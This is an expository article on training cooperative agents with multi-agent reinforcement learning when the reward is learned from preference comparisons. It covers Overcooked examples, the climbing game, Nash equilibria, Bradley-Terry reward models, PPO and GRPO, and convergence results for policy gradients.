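# Training cooperating agents with multi-agent reinforcement learning when the reward is learned

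## The problem and the concepts it needs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. In cooperative problems, all the agents receive the same reward, so they are scored as a team. An engineer usually writes the reward as a formula. When nobody can write a satisfactory one, the designers can fit a function to people's judgements of behaviour and use that function as the reward.

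*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) provides a convenient small example, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move about a grid with onion dispensers, dish dispensers, pots and a serving counter. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At every step each cook chooses one of six actions: move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A game lasts 400 steps. The five layouts require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room the cooks mostly have to keep out of each other's way, whereas in Forced Coordination a counter divides them and neither can serve a soup alone.

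Now suppose nobody awards those 20 points. Instead, people watch recordings of two games at a time and say which one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred games higher totals, and the cooks train on its output. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used nearly this procedure in Overcooked, with 960 recorded games, but a program generated each preference label from the two games' scores. The results therefore test the method only with preferences based on a fixed criterion.

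### Why anyone would learn the reward

Overcooked already has a reward of 20 points per soup, but it is hard to learn from because a cook that acts at random almost never completes a soup. In the experiments of *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), a standard algorithm with only the soup reward could not learn Forced Coordination within a million steps. Practitioners therefore add points for intermediate steps. The default set that Urgun (2026) describes in *GARDEN* gives 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when the kitchen needs one, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Designers have to choose these numbers, and Urgun points out that they must often repeat the work when the environment or the team changes, and that a reward that worked well in one setting can produce unintended behaviour in another.

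Choosing a reward formula is harder when a team has mixed roles. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give the example of mobile robots that explore terrain alongside stationary robots that guard key locations. Any formula has to set how much exploring is worth relative to guarding, and the result tends to be fragile. They also mention qualities such as "fluid teamwork", which a person may recognise at once but be unable to define mathematically.

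One response is to automate writing the formula. Urgun had a large language model write reward programs for Overcooked. On two kitchen layouts the model had not seen, the chosen program raised the task return by 58.2% and 52.5% over the default reward. This is a serious alternative to learning from judgements, but it needs a trustworthy final score, because Urgun's procedure selects programs by the task points they earn. The case for learning from judgements is strongest where no such score exists or where the score leaves out something people care about.

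There is some evidence that scores leave out things people care about in a teammate. In a study by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 241 people each played Hanabi, a cooperative card game with strictly limited communication, with two different AI partners. The team's final score only weakly predicted which partners people liked. How varied a partner's actions were, and how often it made plainly bad or plainly good moves, were better predictors. This counts against the assumption that people simply want the teammate who scores most, although the study covers only one card game and participants judged a partner they had just played with rather than a recording. People's preferences can also differ within the same kitchen. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) represents such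 differences as different weights on the same events, so that picking up an onion may be worth −5, 0 or 5 points, and a tomato 0, 10 or 20.

### Agents, policies and games

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each of its actions, given what the agent has observed so far. The policy of agent i is πᵢ, and the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) collects the policies of all n agents. A joint action is the combination of actions that the agents take at one step. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions, and five cooks would have 7,776. This growth is one reason to give each agent its own policy instead of training a single controller for the team. A trajectory is the record of states and joint actions in one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

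*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), a textbook, orders the models of such problems by generality. In a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, every agent sees the full state of the environment and has its own reward function. The next state and the rewards depend only on the present state and the agents' joint action. The standard model of a cooperative team is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It also has states and joint actions, but all agents share one reward, and each receives only its own observation, which may reveal little of the state. Because the current observation can omit something the agent saw earlier, a policy may depend on the agent's whole history of observations, and practitioners often use a recurrent neural network to encode that history. Overcooked is an easy instance because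 each cook in Urgun's version observes the entire kitchen, although it cannot see what its partner is about to do.

The team's objective is the expected return of the joint policy:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the joint action, r the shared reward, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a soup the team serves 100 steps from now counts for about 7.3 points instead of 20. The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and the policies.

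No single agent controls π, however. Agent i can change only its own policy, and so its problem is

max over πᵢ of J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. A policy that solves this problem for a given π₋ᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ. A joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest is a Nash equilibrium: no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The team optimum is the joint policy with the highest J. It must be a Nash equilibrium, since an agent who could gain by a change of its own would thereby raise the shared return above the maximum.

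A Nash equilibrium need not be a team optimum, as Forced Coordination shows. If both cooks stand still for the whole game, neither can improve on a return of zero by changing only its own policy, because neither can serve a soup alone. The two idle cooks are therefore in a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which is the sum of how much each agent would gain by switching to a best response. The Nash gap for the idle cooks is zero, although the team optimum serves soup repeatedly. The climbing game, a two-agent game with a three-by-three payoff table, has a less obvious example of a suboptimal equilibrium.

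Most cooperative methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use the full state, all observations and the joint action. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. This suits teams that learn in a simulator and then work where communication is slow or absent. A learned reward fits in easily because the agents need the reward model only during training. The model can therefore take the full state and the joint action as input, even if no single agent ever sees them.

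### How a policy improves

Q-learning works by estimating values. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for the return that follows if an agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, and it corrects the number after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for picking up an onion is 4, the action earns no reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.9 the target is 9, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.5. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random actions to explore. A table of estimates is impractical for large problems, so deep Q-networks replace it with a neural network. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent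 Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that these networks train on a store of past steps and take their targets from a second copy of the network that changes only periodically, because errors otherwise compound.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable in proportion to the return that follows it:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a) ]

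The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make action a more likely, and Q(s, a) determines how far to move them. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this family, estimates Q as the return the agent obtained after the action. Such estimates are very noisy. If the team serves five soups in a game, the early steps all get credit for them, including those a cook spent walking into a wall. Most later methods therefore use the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate these values while the first network, the actor, chooses the actions.

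Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, restrains how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds ρ within the stated bounds. With the common choice ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6. This is a removal of incentive and not a strict barrier, but it usually suffices to let the algorithm reuse a batch for several updates without the policy running away from the data. Carroll and colleagues trained cooks with PPO in self-play, where an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Urgun used the multi-agent variant, MAPPO, in which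 the critic receives the observations of both cooks during training while the actor receives only its own.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of complete attempts from one starting point, such as a question put to a language model, and compares each attempt with the others. An attempt's advantage is its return minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four attempts with returns of 0, 20, 20 and 40 have an average of 20 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. In the simplest form, every step of an attempt receives the same advantage. GRPO removes the work of training a critic, but it needs many attempts from the same starting point, and the policy learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same return.

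Designers can add a KL penalty to any of these objectives to keep the trained policy π close to a reference policy π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s) over the actions that π takes. An action with probability 0.9 under the trained policy and 0.3 under the reference contributes log 3, or about 1.1, each time the agent takes it. Training then maximises the learned return minus β times the divergence, so a larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference, which is often the policy from which training began. The penalty is useful with a learned reward because the reward model was trained on certain kinds of behaviour, and its output is unreliable for very different behaviour.

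Zhang and colleagues used a similar penalty. At each step they added β times the log-probability of the joint action under a policy that imitates the recorded games. Without this term their Overcooked team scored 0. With β = 1 it averaged about 150, varying greatly from run to run, and with β = 10 it averaged 239. The effect was this large in large part because the agents learned only from recordings, so they could never discover by playing that they had overrated an untried action. Agents that can play new games can correct such mistakes themselves, so for them the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward model.

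### From comparisons to a reward

The link between a person's choice and a number is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R(τ) be the return of trajectory τ. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers τ to another trajectory τ′ as

P(τ ≻ τ′) = exp R(τ) / ( exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′) )

Equivalently, the log-odds of the preference equal R(τ) − R(τ′). If one recorded game has a return of 2 and another a return of 1, the judge prefers the first with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. The probability of preferring the game with the higher return is near 0.5 when the returns are close and approaches 1 as the difference grows.

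To fit a reward model, the designers turn the formula round. They do not know R, but they have the choices. They let a network r̂ assign a reward to each state and joint action, add these up over a game to get its learned return, and adjust the network until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. With y = 1 when the judge preferred τ and y = 0 when the judge preferred τ′, the cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

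L = −[ y log P(τ ≻ τ′) + (1 − y) log P(τ′ ≻ τ) ]

and training minimises its average over the dataset. In the example above, a judge who picks the game with learned return 2 produces a loss of 0.31. A judge who picks the other produces a loss of 1.31, and the resulting correction to the difference in returns is 2.7 times as strong.

The model uses only differences in return, so games with returns of 102 and 101 would give the same probability of 0.73, and comparisons between games of equal length cannot show whether every step carries a constant bonus. The scale of the returns does matter. If they were raw Overcooked points, one extra soup would make a difference of 20, and the model would predict that a judge chooses the worse game about once in 500 million comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore standardised the returns before simulating preferences. A label also contains little information,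 because a single choice between two games covers 400 steps by two cooks and does not identify which step or cook made the difference.

*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) extends this method from single agents to a team of one person and one machine, with a reward that depends on the state and both members' actions. The formula hardly changes, but its assumptions about people are open to doubt for both teams and single agents. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways in which real preferences depart from a single fixed score: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and in complex cases can be circular. If a judge prefers game A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of returns agrees with all three choices, so the fitted model is a compromise between them.

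### Two sources of difficulty

The usual procedure, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out for single policies, loops through collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and improving the policy, typically with PPO. Put a team into that loop and agent i's problem becomes

max over πᵢ of J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; r̂)

where r̂ has taken the place of the reward that the designers have in mind. Agent i controls neither π₋ᵢ nor r̂.

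The other agents change because they are learning too. Suppose one cook has learned to wait at the lower end of the counter, where its partner leaves the onions. If the partner then finds a shorter route and starts leaving them at the upper end, the first cook's habit becomes useless, even though the kitchen and the reward have not changed. From a single agent's point of view, the environment is non-stationary, and it would be even with a perfect reward. Yuan and colleagues note that this non-stationarity removes any guarantee that the agent's learning will converge.

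The learned reward is an estimate, even when the partner is fixed or absent. A policy can therefore raise the learned return while the true return, the one the designers care about, stays flat or falls. If the designers collect new comparisons and refit the reward model during training, the estimate also changes, so a game that earned a learned return of 2 last week may earn 1.5 today.

Experimenters can separate the two causes of failure. If they hold the teammates' policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so a policy that does well on the learned return but badly on the true return suggests a fault in the reward model. If they replace the learned reward with a trusted one, any remaining failure comes from learning together or from the algorithm. In ordinary training the two causes are hard to separate, because people compare games played by a team that is still changing.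 Bhambri and colleagues saw some evidence of this in driving and locomotion tasks with a simulated human partner. When the partner drew one of three policies for each game instead of always following the same one, the team's performance dropped, and they report that reward learning suffered as well. *O-MAPL*, a 2025 method for learning from recorded comparisons, merges reward fitting and team training into one stage, on the grounds that keeping them separate makes training unstable.

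## What the agents should converge to

Even with a fixed reward model, where only the agents change during training, the designers have to decide which joint policy would count as success. If all the agents share one reward, the natural target is the team optimum, and a weaker one is any Nash equilibrium. If the agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, and an equilibrium is usually the most the designers can ask for.

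A training method's guarantees depend largely on who chooses the actions. A single controller choosing the team's joint action faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so Q-learning can find the team optimum if it tries every joint action often enough. But the controller needs a value for every joint action, and its policy may rely on observations that no single agent will have after training. When each agent improves its own policy, existing proofs mostly guarantee a Nash equilibrium, and only for certain games and kinds of update. If the agents have different rewards, even that guarantee fails in general. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-step games, so probably no efficient method works for all such games.

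### The climbing game

Even in a one-step game, an equilibrium can be worse than the team optimum. In the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998), agent 1 picks a row of a payoff table, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
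| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team optimum is row 1 with column 1. Row 2 with column 2 is also a Nash equilibrium, because if only one agent switches, the team's payoff falls from 7 to 6, 0 or −30.

Early in training, each agent sees its partner act roughly at random. Against a partner that picks every column equally often, row 1 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, row 2 averages −5.67 and row 3 averages 1.67. The columns average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore come to prefer their third action, which gives a reward of 5. With agent 2 in column 3, agent 1 can get 0, 6 or 5, so it moves to row 2. With agent 1 in row 2, agent 2 can get −30, 7 or 6, so it moves to column 2, and play stays there with a reward of 7. To reach 11, both agents would have to switch to their first action at the same time. An agent that switches alone lowers the team's reward by 37 points.

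Claus and Boutilier observed this climb from 5 to 6 to 7 in two Q-learners that played the game repeatedly. They also proved that such learners reach some equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, every agent keeps trying every action, and exploration fades towards zero. They caution that each later step of the climb is slower because exploration fades, so the guarantee may be of little practical use in complicated games.

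This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as a preference for a suboptimal equilibrium over an optimal one, which arises because each agent's action in the suboptimal equilibrium does better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others. The paper adds that this requires at least three actions per agent, and a two-action table shows why. Suppose the shared payoffs are 10 and 5 on the diagonal, x in the upper right cell and y in the lower left. If its partner acts uniformly at random, agent 1 prefers its second action only if y − x is more than 5, and agent 2 only if x − y is more than 5, so they cannot both prefer their second actions.

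Row 1 becomes attractive once agent 2 plays column 1 more than 61% of the time, if agent 2 divides its other choices evenly between columns 2 and 3. The threshold rises to 73% if its other choices are all column 2, as they would be after the climb to 7. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a threshold of 40% for a milder table, where the agents earn 3 for choosing the best action together and lose 6 when only one of them chooses it. A partner choosing at random among three actions would pick the best one only a third of the time, which is below even that threshold.

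Giving agents more information during training does not by itself solve the problem. Some of Claus and Boutilier's agents learned a value for each joint action, but they weighted those values by how often the partner had played each of its actions, and so did little better than agents that ignored their partners. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that in this game a critic that uses both agents' actions gives each actor the same expected gradient as a critic of its own. In an experiment by Albrecht and colleagues, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic also stopped at 7. Methods that split the team's value into a part for each agent also have trouble with this table.

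Agents do better here if they judge an action by its best result instead of its average, because row 1 then scores 11, row 2 scores 7 and row 3 scores 5. Albrecht and colleagues' Pareto actor-critic applies this idea by updating each agent as though its partners would choose whatever maximises the return. It reaches 11, but searching over partners' actions takes a lot of computation in larger teams. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic version of MAPPO also reaches 11, while the ordinary version does not. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) instead train the agents first on versions of the task with an altered reward, then transfer what the agents have learned to the original task.

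Optimism can mislead agents when rewards are noisy. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) describes a variant of the climbing game in which the middle cell gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best result will prefer it to the certain 11. A reward model that overrates one cell could mislead agents in the same way. Optimism also fails when there are two equally good optima. Claus and Boutilier tested a game with a reward of 10 in each of two opposite corners of the table and a penalty if the agents aimed for different corners. Purely optimistic agents could not settle on one corner, but agents coordinated once they weighted each action's best result by the probability that the partner would choose the matching action.

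What the agents can see also affects which joint policy they learn. Palmer and colleagues built the climbing game into a grid world where two firefighters each make one irrevocable choice. Independent learners mostly found better joint policies when they could watch each other choose than when they could not.

Whether 11 is worth pursuing depends on how reliably the agents act. Suppose each agent carries out its intended action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise slips to one of the other two at random. The average reward is 11(1 − ε)² − 30ε(1 − ε) + 4.5ε² when they aim for 11 and 5(1 − ε)² + 3ε(1 − ε) − 10.5ε² when they aim for 5. The two are equal at ε = 1/6. If the agents slip more often than that, the team does better aiming for 5, even though that cell is not an equilibrium of the original table. Designers who expect slips, for instance because one team member is a person, should therefore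 include slips in the training environment, so that the team optimum allows for them.

### Taking turns

The climb to 7 is an example of alternating best responses. One agent at a time switches to a best response while the others keep their policies fixed, and an agent switches only if doing so raises its return. When the agents share a return, this process can only end in a Nash equilibrium. Every switch raises the shared return, so the team can never come back to a joint policy it has left. If there are finitely many joint policies, the switching must therefore stop, and when it stops, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

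The proof covers a Dec-POMDP of fixed length with finitely many observations and actions. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and an agent with fixed partners always has a deterministic best response. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives the result for any finite game with a potential, which is a single function that rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff. A shared return is the simplest potential. The best responses must be exact, but deep reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones, so designers should check that a new policy raised the return before they accept it.

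*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) explains that in a potential game, best-response dynamics stop under any order of turns, as long as every agent that could gain eventually gets a turn. In other games, a fixed rotation can cycle forever where a random order would find an equilibrium.

The starting point, by contrast, can decide which equilibrium the agents reach. If agent 1 moves first in the climbing game, play ends at a payoff of 11 when it starts in column 1 and 7 when it starts in either of the other columns. A random start therefore reaches 11 one time in three, and a designer who keeps the best of ten random starts misses it with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. Restarts take little computation in a small game, but in a large one the share of good starts may be tiny and is unknown in advance.

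The proof also holds when the return is learned, so alternating best responses on a fixed reward model will stop at an equilibrium of the learned return, however good or bad that joint policy is for the designers. One turn is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium, because training a language model against a fixed partner yields at most a best response to that partner, and the partner might still gain by changing its own policy.

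### Moving at the same time

Most training algorithms update all the agents at once, using the same batch of games. The proof then no longer holds, because two changes that would each help alone can do harm together. Wei and Luke's example of miscoordination is a game with two actions, a and b, in which the agents earn 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. Suppose agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays b. If each switches to the best response to the other's current action, agent 1 moves to b and agent 2 to a. They still do not match, and they keep swapping indefinitely. If only one had switched, they would have matched. Randomizing when each agent updates fixes this. If each agent updates with probability one half in every round, exactly one of them switches in half of the rounds on average, and they match after two rounds on average.

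In the climbing game, too, simultaneous best responses can trap the agents in a cycle. From row 1 and column 2, agent 1 moves to row 2 while agent 2 moves to column 1, and the next round takes them back. Both cells have a payoff of −30. Of the nine possible starting cells, four lead into this cycle and four lead to the cell with payoff 7. The agents get 11 only if they start at the cell with that payoff. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that such cycles are typical of two-agent potential games with random payoffs and many actions per agent. The agents soon alternate between two joint actions near two different equilibria. In simulations with three or more agents, play usually reached an equilibrium quickly, so the two-agent case may be the worst.

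Smaller updates can prevent the swapping. In the matching game, suppose agent 1 plays a with probability ½ + d and agent 2 with probability ½ − d, and each adjusts its probability by η times the slope of the shared return. Every round multiplies d by 1 − 20η. If η is above 0.1, d grows until the agents jump between opposite corners, as they do with best responses. If η is below 0.1, d shrinks towards zero, where both agents mix evenly and earn 5. This equilibrium is unstable, so the slightest imbalance moves the agents towards a match. The step size also matters in other potential games. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) study a different simultaneous rule and find convergence in some cases, and limit cycles or chaos in others.

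### Independent policy gradients

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that simultaneous gradient steps do find an equilibrium in a broad class of games with many steps, provided that the steps are small enough. Write Vᵢ(π) for agent i's expected return. A game is a Markov potential game if there is one function Φ such that, from every starting state,

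Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and all policies. When one agent changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly the amount that this agent gains or loses. A team that shares one reward and observes the full state meets the condition, with its expected return J as the potential.

In the algorithm, each agent follows the gradient of its own return and needs to know only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. By the equation above, agent i's gradient of Vᵢ is also its gradient of Φ. The agents' simultaneous steps therefore add up to a single gradient step on Φ, which cannot lower Φ if it is small enough. The rest of the proof shows that a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change to it would raise Φ. This part relies on the known result that an agent whose partners are fixed cannot get stuck at a policy that is only locally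 best, because it faces a single-agent problem.

With exact gradients, the agents reach a joint policy where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². If they estimate the gradients from sampled games, the number is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes 64 times as many updates instead of 4. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, full observation, and a separately adjustable probability for every action in every state. The distribution of starting states must also give enough weight to every state that the policies might visit, and agents that learn from samples must keep exploring at a set rate. For two agents with six actions each and γ = 0.99, the step size in the theorem is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the bound on the number of updates includes a factor of ten billion. The theorem therefore explains why simultaneous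 learning can work, but it can't be used to decide how long to train a team of cooks.

The theorem also guarantees only an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any joint policy that maximises the potential is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium maximises the potential. In the climbing game, the equilibrium with a reward of 7 satisfies the theorem, just as the one with a reward of 11 does. So does the joint policy in which each agent plays its first action with probability 5/16 and its third with probability 11/16, which gives an average reward of only 3.44, although a small disturbance would drive the agents away from it.

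Later work relaxes some of the conditions. It proves convergence for natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities, and for function approximation instead of a table. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers games where the potential matches each agent's gains only up to an error α and the agents need not update at the same time.

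For a Dec-POMDP, the most restrictive condition is full observation, which Jordan and Kamgarpour replace with other conditions. Each agent's actions must affect only its own part of the state, so that the agents interact solely through the reward. An agent's uncertainty about its state must also depend less and less on older observations, so that a policy can work from a short window of recent ones. Under these conditions, and with sufficient coverage of the possible windows, independent learners without communication reach an approximate equilibrium, and the resources they need do not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Robots that move separately towards a joint goal may meet these conditions, but Overcooked does not, because the cooks block each other's way and use the same pots.

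### When the agents have different rewards

Designers may fit a separate reward model for each agent because the agents have different jobs or because different people judge them. Even two models fitted to the same judgements will disagree somewhere. Each agent i then maximises J(π; r̂ᵢ), where r̂ᵢ is its own reward model, so the game is no longer purely cooperative.

Some disagreements between reward models are harmless. Suppose that in the matching game one agent's model gives 10 for matching on a and 8 for matching on b, while the other agent's model gives 8 and 10. The game still has a potential, so alternating best responses eventually stop. But if one cook's model gives more reward for working at the same counter and the other's gives more for working apart, one of them will always want to move, and alternating best responses never end.

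Agents can also have a conflict that doesn't show in the rewards for single steps. Leonardos and colleagues construct a game with two states. In one state agent A receives 2 and agent B receives 0, and in the other the amounts are reversed, whatever the agents do. Their actions determine only the next state. The state stays the same if they choose the same action and changes if they choose different ones. The agents have nothing to compete for within a step, but each wants to spend its time in a different state and can always counter a fixed choice by the other, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium. Checking that two reward models are compatible at every step is therefore not enough to show that the agents will settle.

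Where equilibria exist, they can be bad for every agent. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents each get a reward of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner gets −1. In a single round, an agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If the agents play repeatedly, there are also cooperative equilibria, but agents that simply maximise their own return rarely find them.

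Designers who control every agent can simply train them all on one combined reward, such as the average of the learned reward models. This restores a shared return and the guarantees that come with it, though someone has to choose the weights. Learning-aware policy gradients are more useful when separate owners train their own agents and no one can impose a common reward.

An ordinary policy gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed. A learning-aware one also counts how an agent's actions will change what the partner learns. The best-known early method, LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, follows the gradient of

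Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ + Δθ₋ᵢ)

where θᵢ and θ₋ᵢ are the parameters of the agent's and the partner's policies, and Δθ₋ᵢ is the update that the partner is about to make, which itself depends on θᵢ. LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters and has to differentiate through the partner's update.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid both requirements by treating a long series of games, during which the partner keeps learning, as a single episode. The partner learns from B games in parallel. Their method multiplies ∇ log π for an action in game b by

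(1/B) · [ the remaining return in game b + the later returns in all B parallel games ]

where "later" means after the partner's next update. An action affects the rest of its own game directly, but through the partner's update it affects every game that follows. When the researchers left the other parallel games out of the calculation, the agents went back to defecting.

In their experiments, the effect of learning awareness depended on the partner. A learning-aware agent extorted an ordinary learner by steering it into cooperating on terms that favoured the learning-aware agent. When two such extortionate agents then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Mixed groups of ordinary and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents, trained from scratch, stayed at mutual defection. The same pattern appeared in a small video game in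 which two agents harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) obtained cooperation by the same mechanism from ordinary decentralised reinforcement learning, using sequence models and a varied set of partners.

These experiments all used fixed payoffs. With learned rewards, extortion would carry an extra risk, because a learning-aware agent steers its partner towards whatever its own reward model rates highly. If that model is wrong, both agents could end up pursuing the wrong outcomes.

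## Collecting judgements and fitting the reward

Before agents can train on a learned reward, the designers must choose who judges, what the judge compares, and whether the reward model gives one reward to the team or a separate one to each agent. These choices depend on each other. For example, comparisons of whole games provide enough information to fit a team reward, but not a separate reward for each agent. If designers fit individual rewards to such comparisons, the model can match every label and still train an agent to do the wrong thing.

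### Who judges

The best-known version of the method, described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), relied on a human overseer to compare short segments of a single agent's behaviour. For tasks without a known score, Christiano and colleagues stated a goal in words, asked a person how well the agent met it, and presented videos of the result.

The main reason to learn a reward is that people can judge qualities that nobody can put into a formula, but people are slow at labelling. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, trained each reward model for a swarm of uncrewed boats on 10,000 simulated episodes. At 30 seconds an episode, a person would need about 83 hours to label them. They instead had ChatGPT write a program that labelled the episodes by fixed criteria, such as whether boats crossed each other's paths dangerously.

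Rules give consistent labels at almost no cost, and an experimenter who knows the rule can check whether the reward model has recovered it. But a rule that scores two segments and picks the higher score is already a reward function, so the designers could train the agents on that score directly. Experiments with such labels show how much performance is lost when a method is trained only on comparisons of a known score, but they reveal little about how well it works with human judgement. Zhang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and Mu and colleagues all used labels from programs, so this limit applies to much of the evidence on learned team rewards.

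A language model can judge events without a scoring formula if someone describes them to it in words. The *O-MAPL* experiments used labels from rules and from a language model. In *DPM*, Kang and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare the contributions of individual agents in StarCraft battles. One drawback of this approach, according to *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that every environment needs a detailed text description. Another is that if the language model systematically overrates one style of play, more labels from it will not remove the error.

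### What the judge compares

In the simplest comparison, a judge picks the better of two joint trajectories of the whole team. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, do this for teams of language models that write, code, use tools and plan travel. Because the agents share an objective, a label on the joint result applies directly to what the designers care about. Many tasks also can't be divided into meaningful subtasks, and dividing those that can may rule out the best joint solution. The researchers take their trajectories from the agents they are training instead of adapting a single-agent dataset, so that the data show cooperation these agents can achieve. They then keep the pairs whose winners have the highest returns, which requires a score as well as comparisons.

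However, whole teams are hard to judge. Mu and colleagues give the example of a battle game, where they expect that assessing attackers, defenders and supporters together will overload the judge and lead to errors. A team label can also be wrong for one member. Kou and colleagues describe a case with three agents where the third does better in the segment that the judge rejects. Training on the team label alone pushes this agent towards its worse behaviour.

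A judge can instead follow one agent and compare what it did in two segments. This works for teams with mixed roles, because the judge compares a scout only with itself. The judge must still watch the teammates, because whether a cook was right to wait at the counter depends on what its partner was doing.

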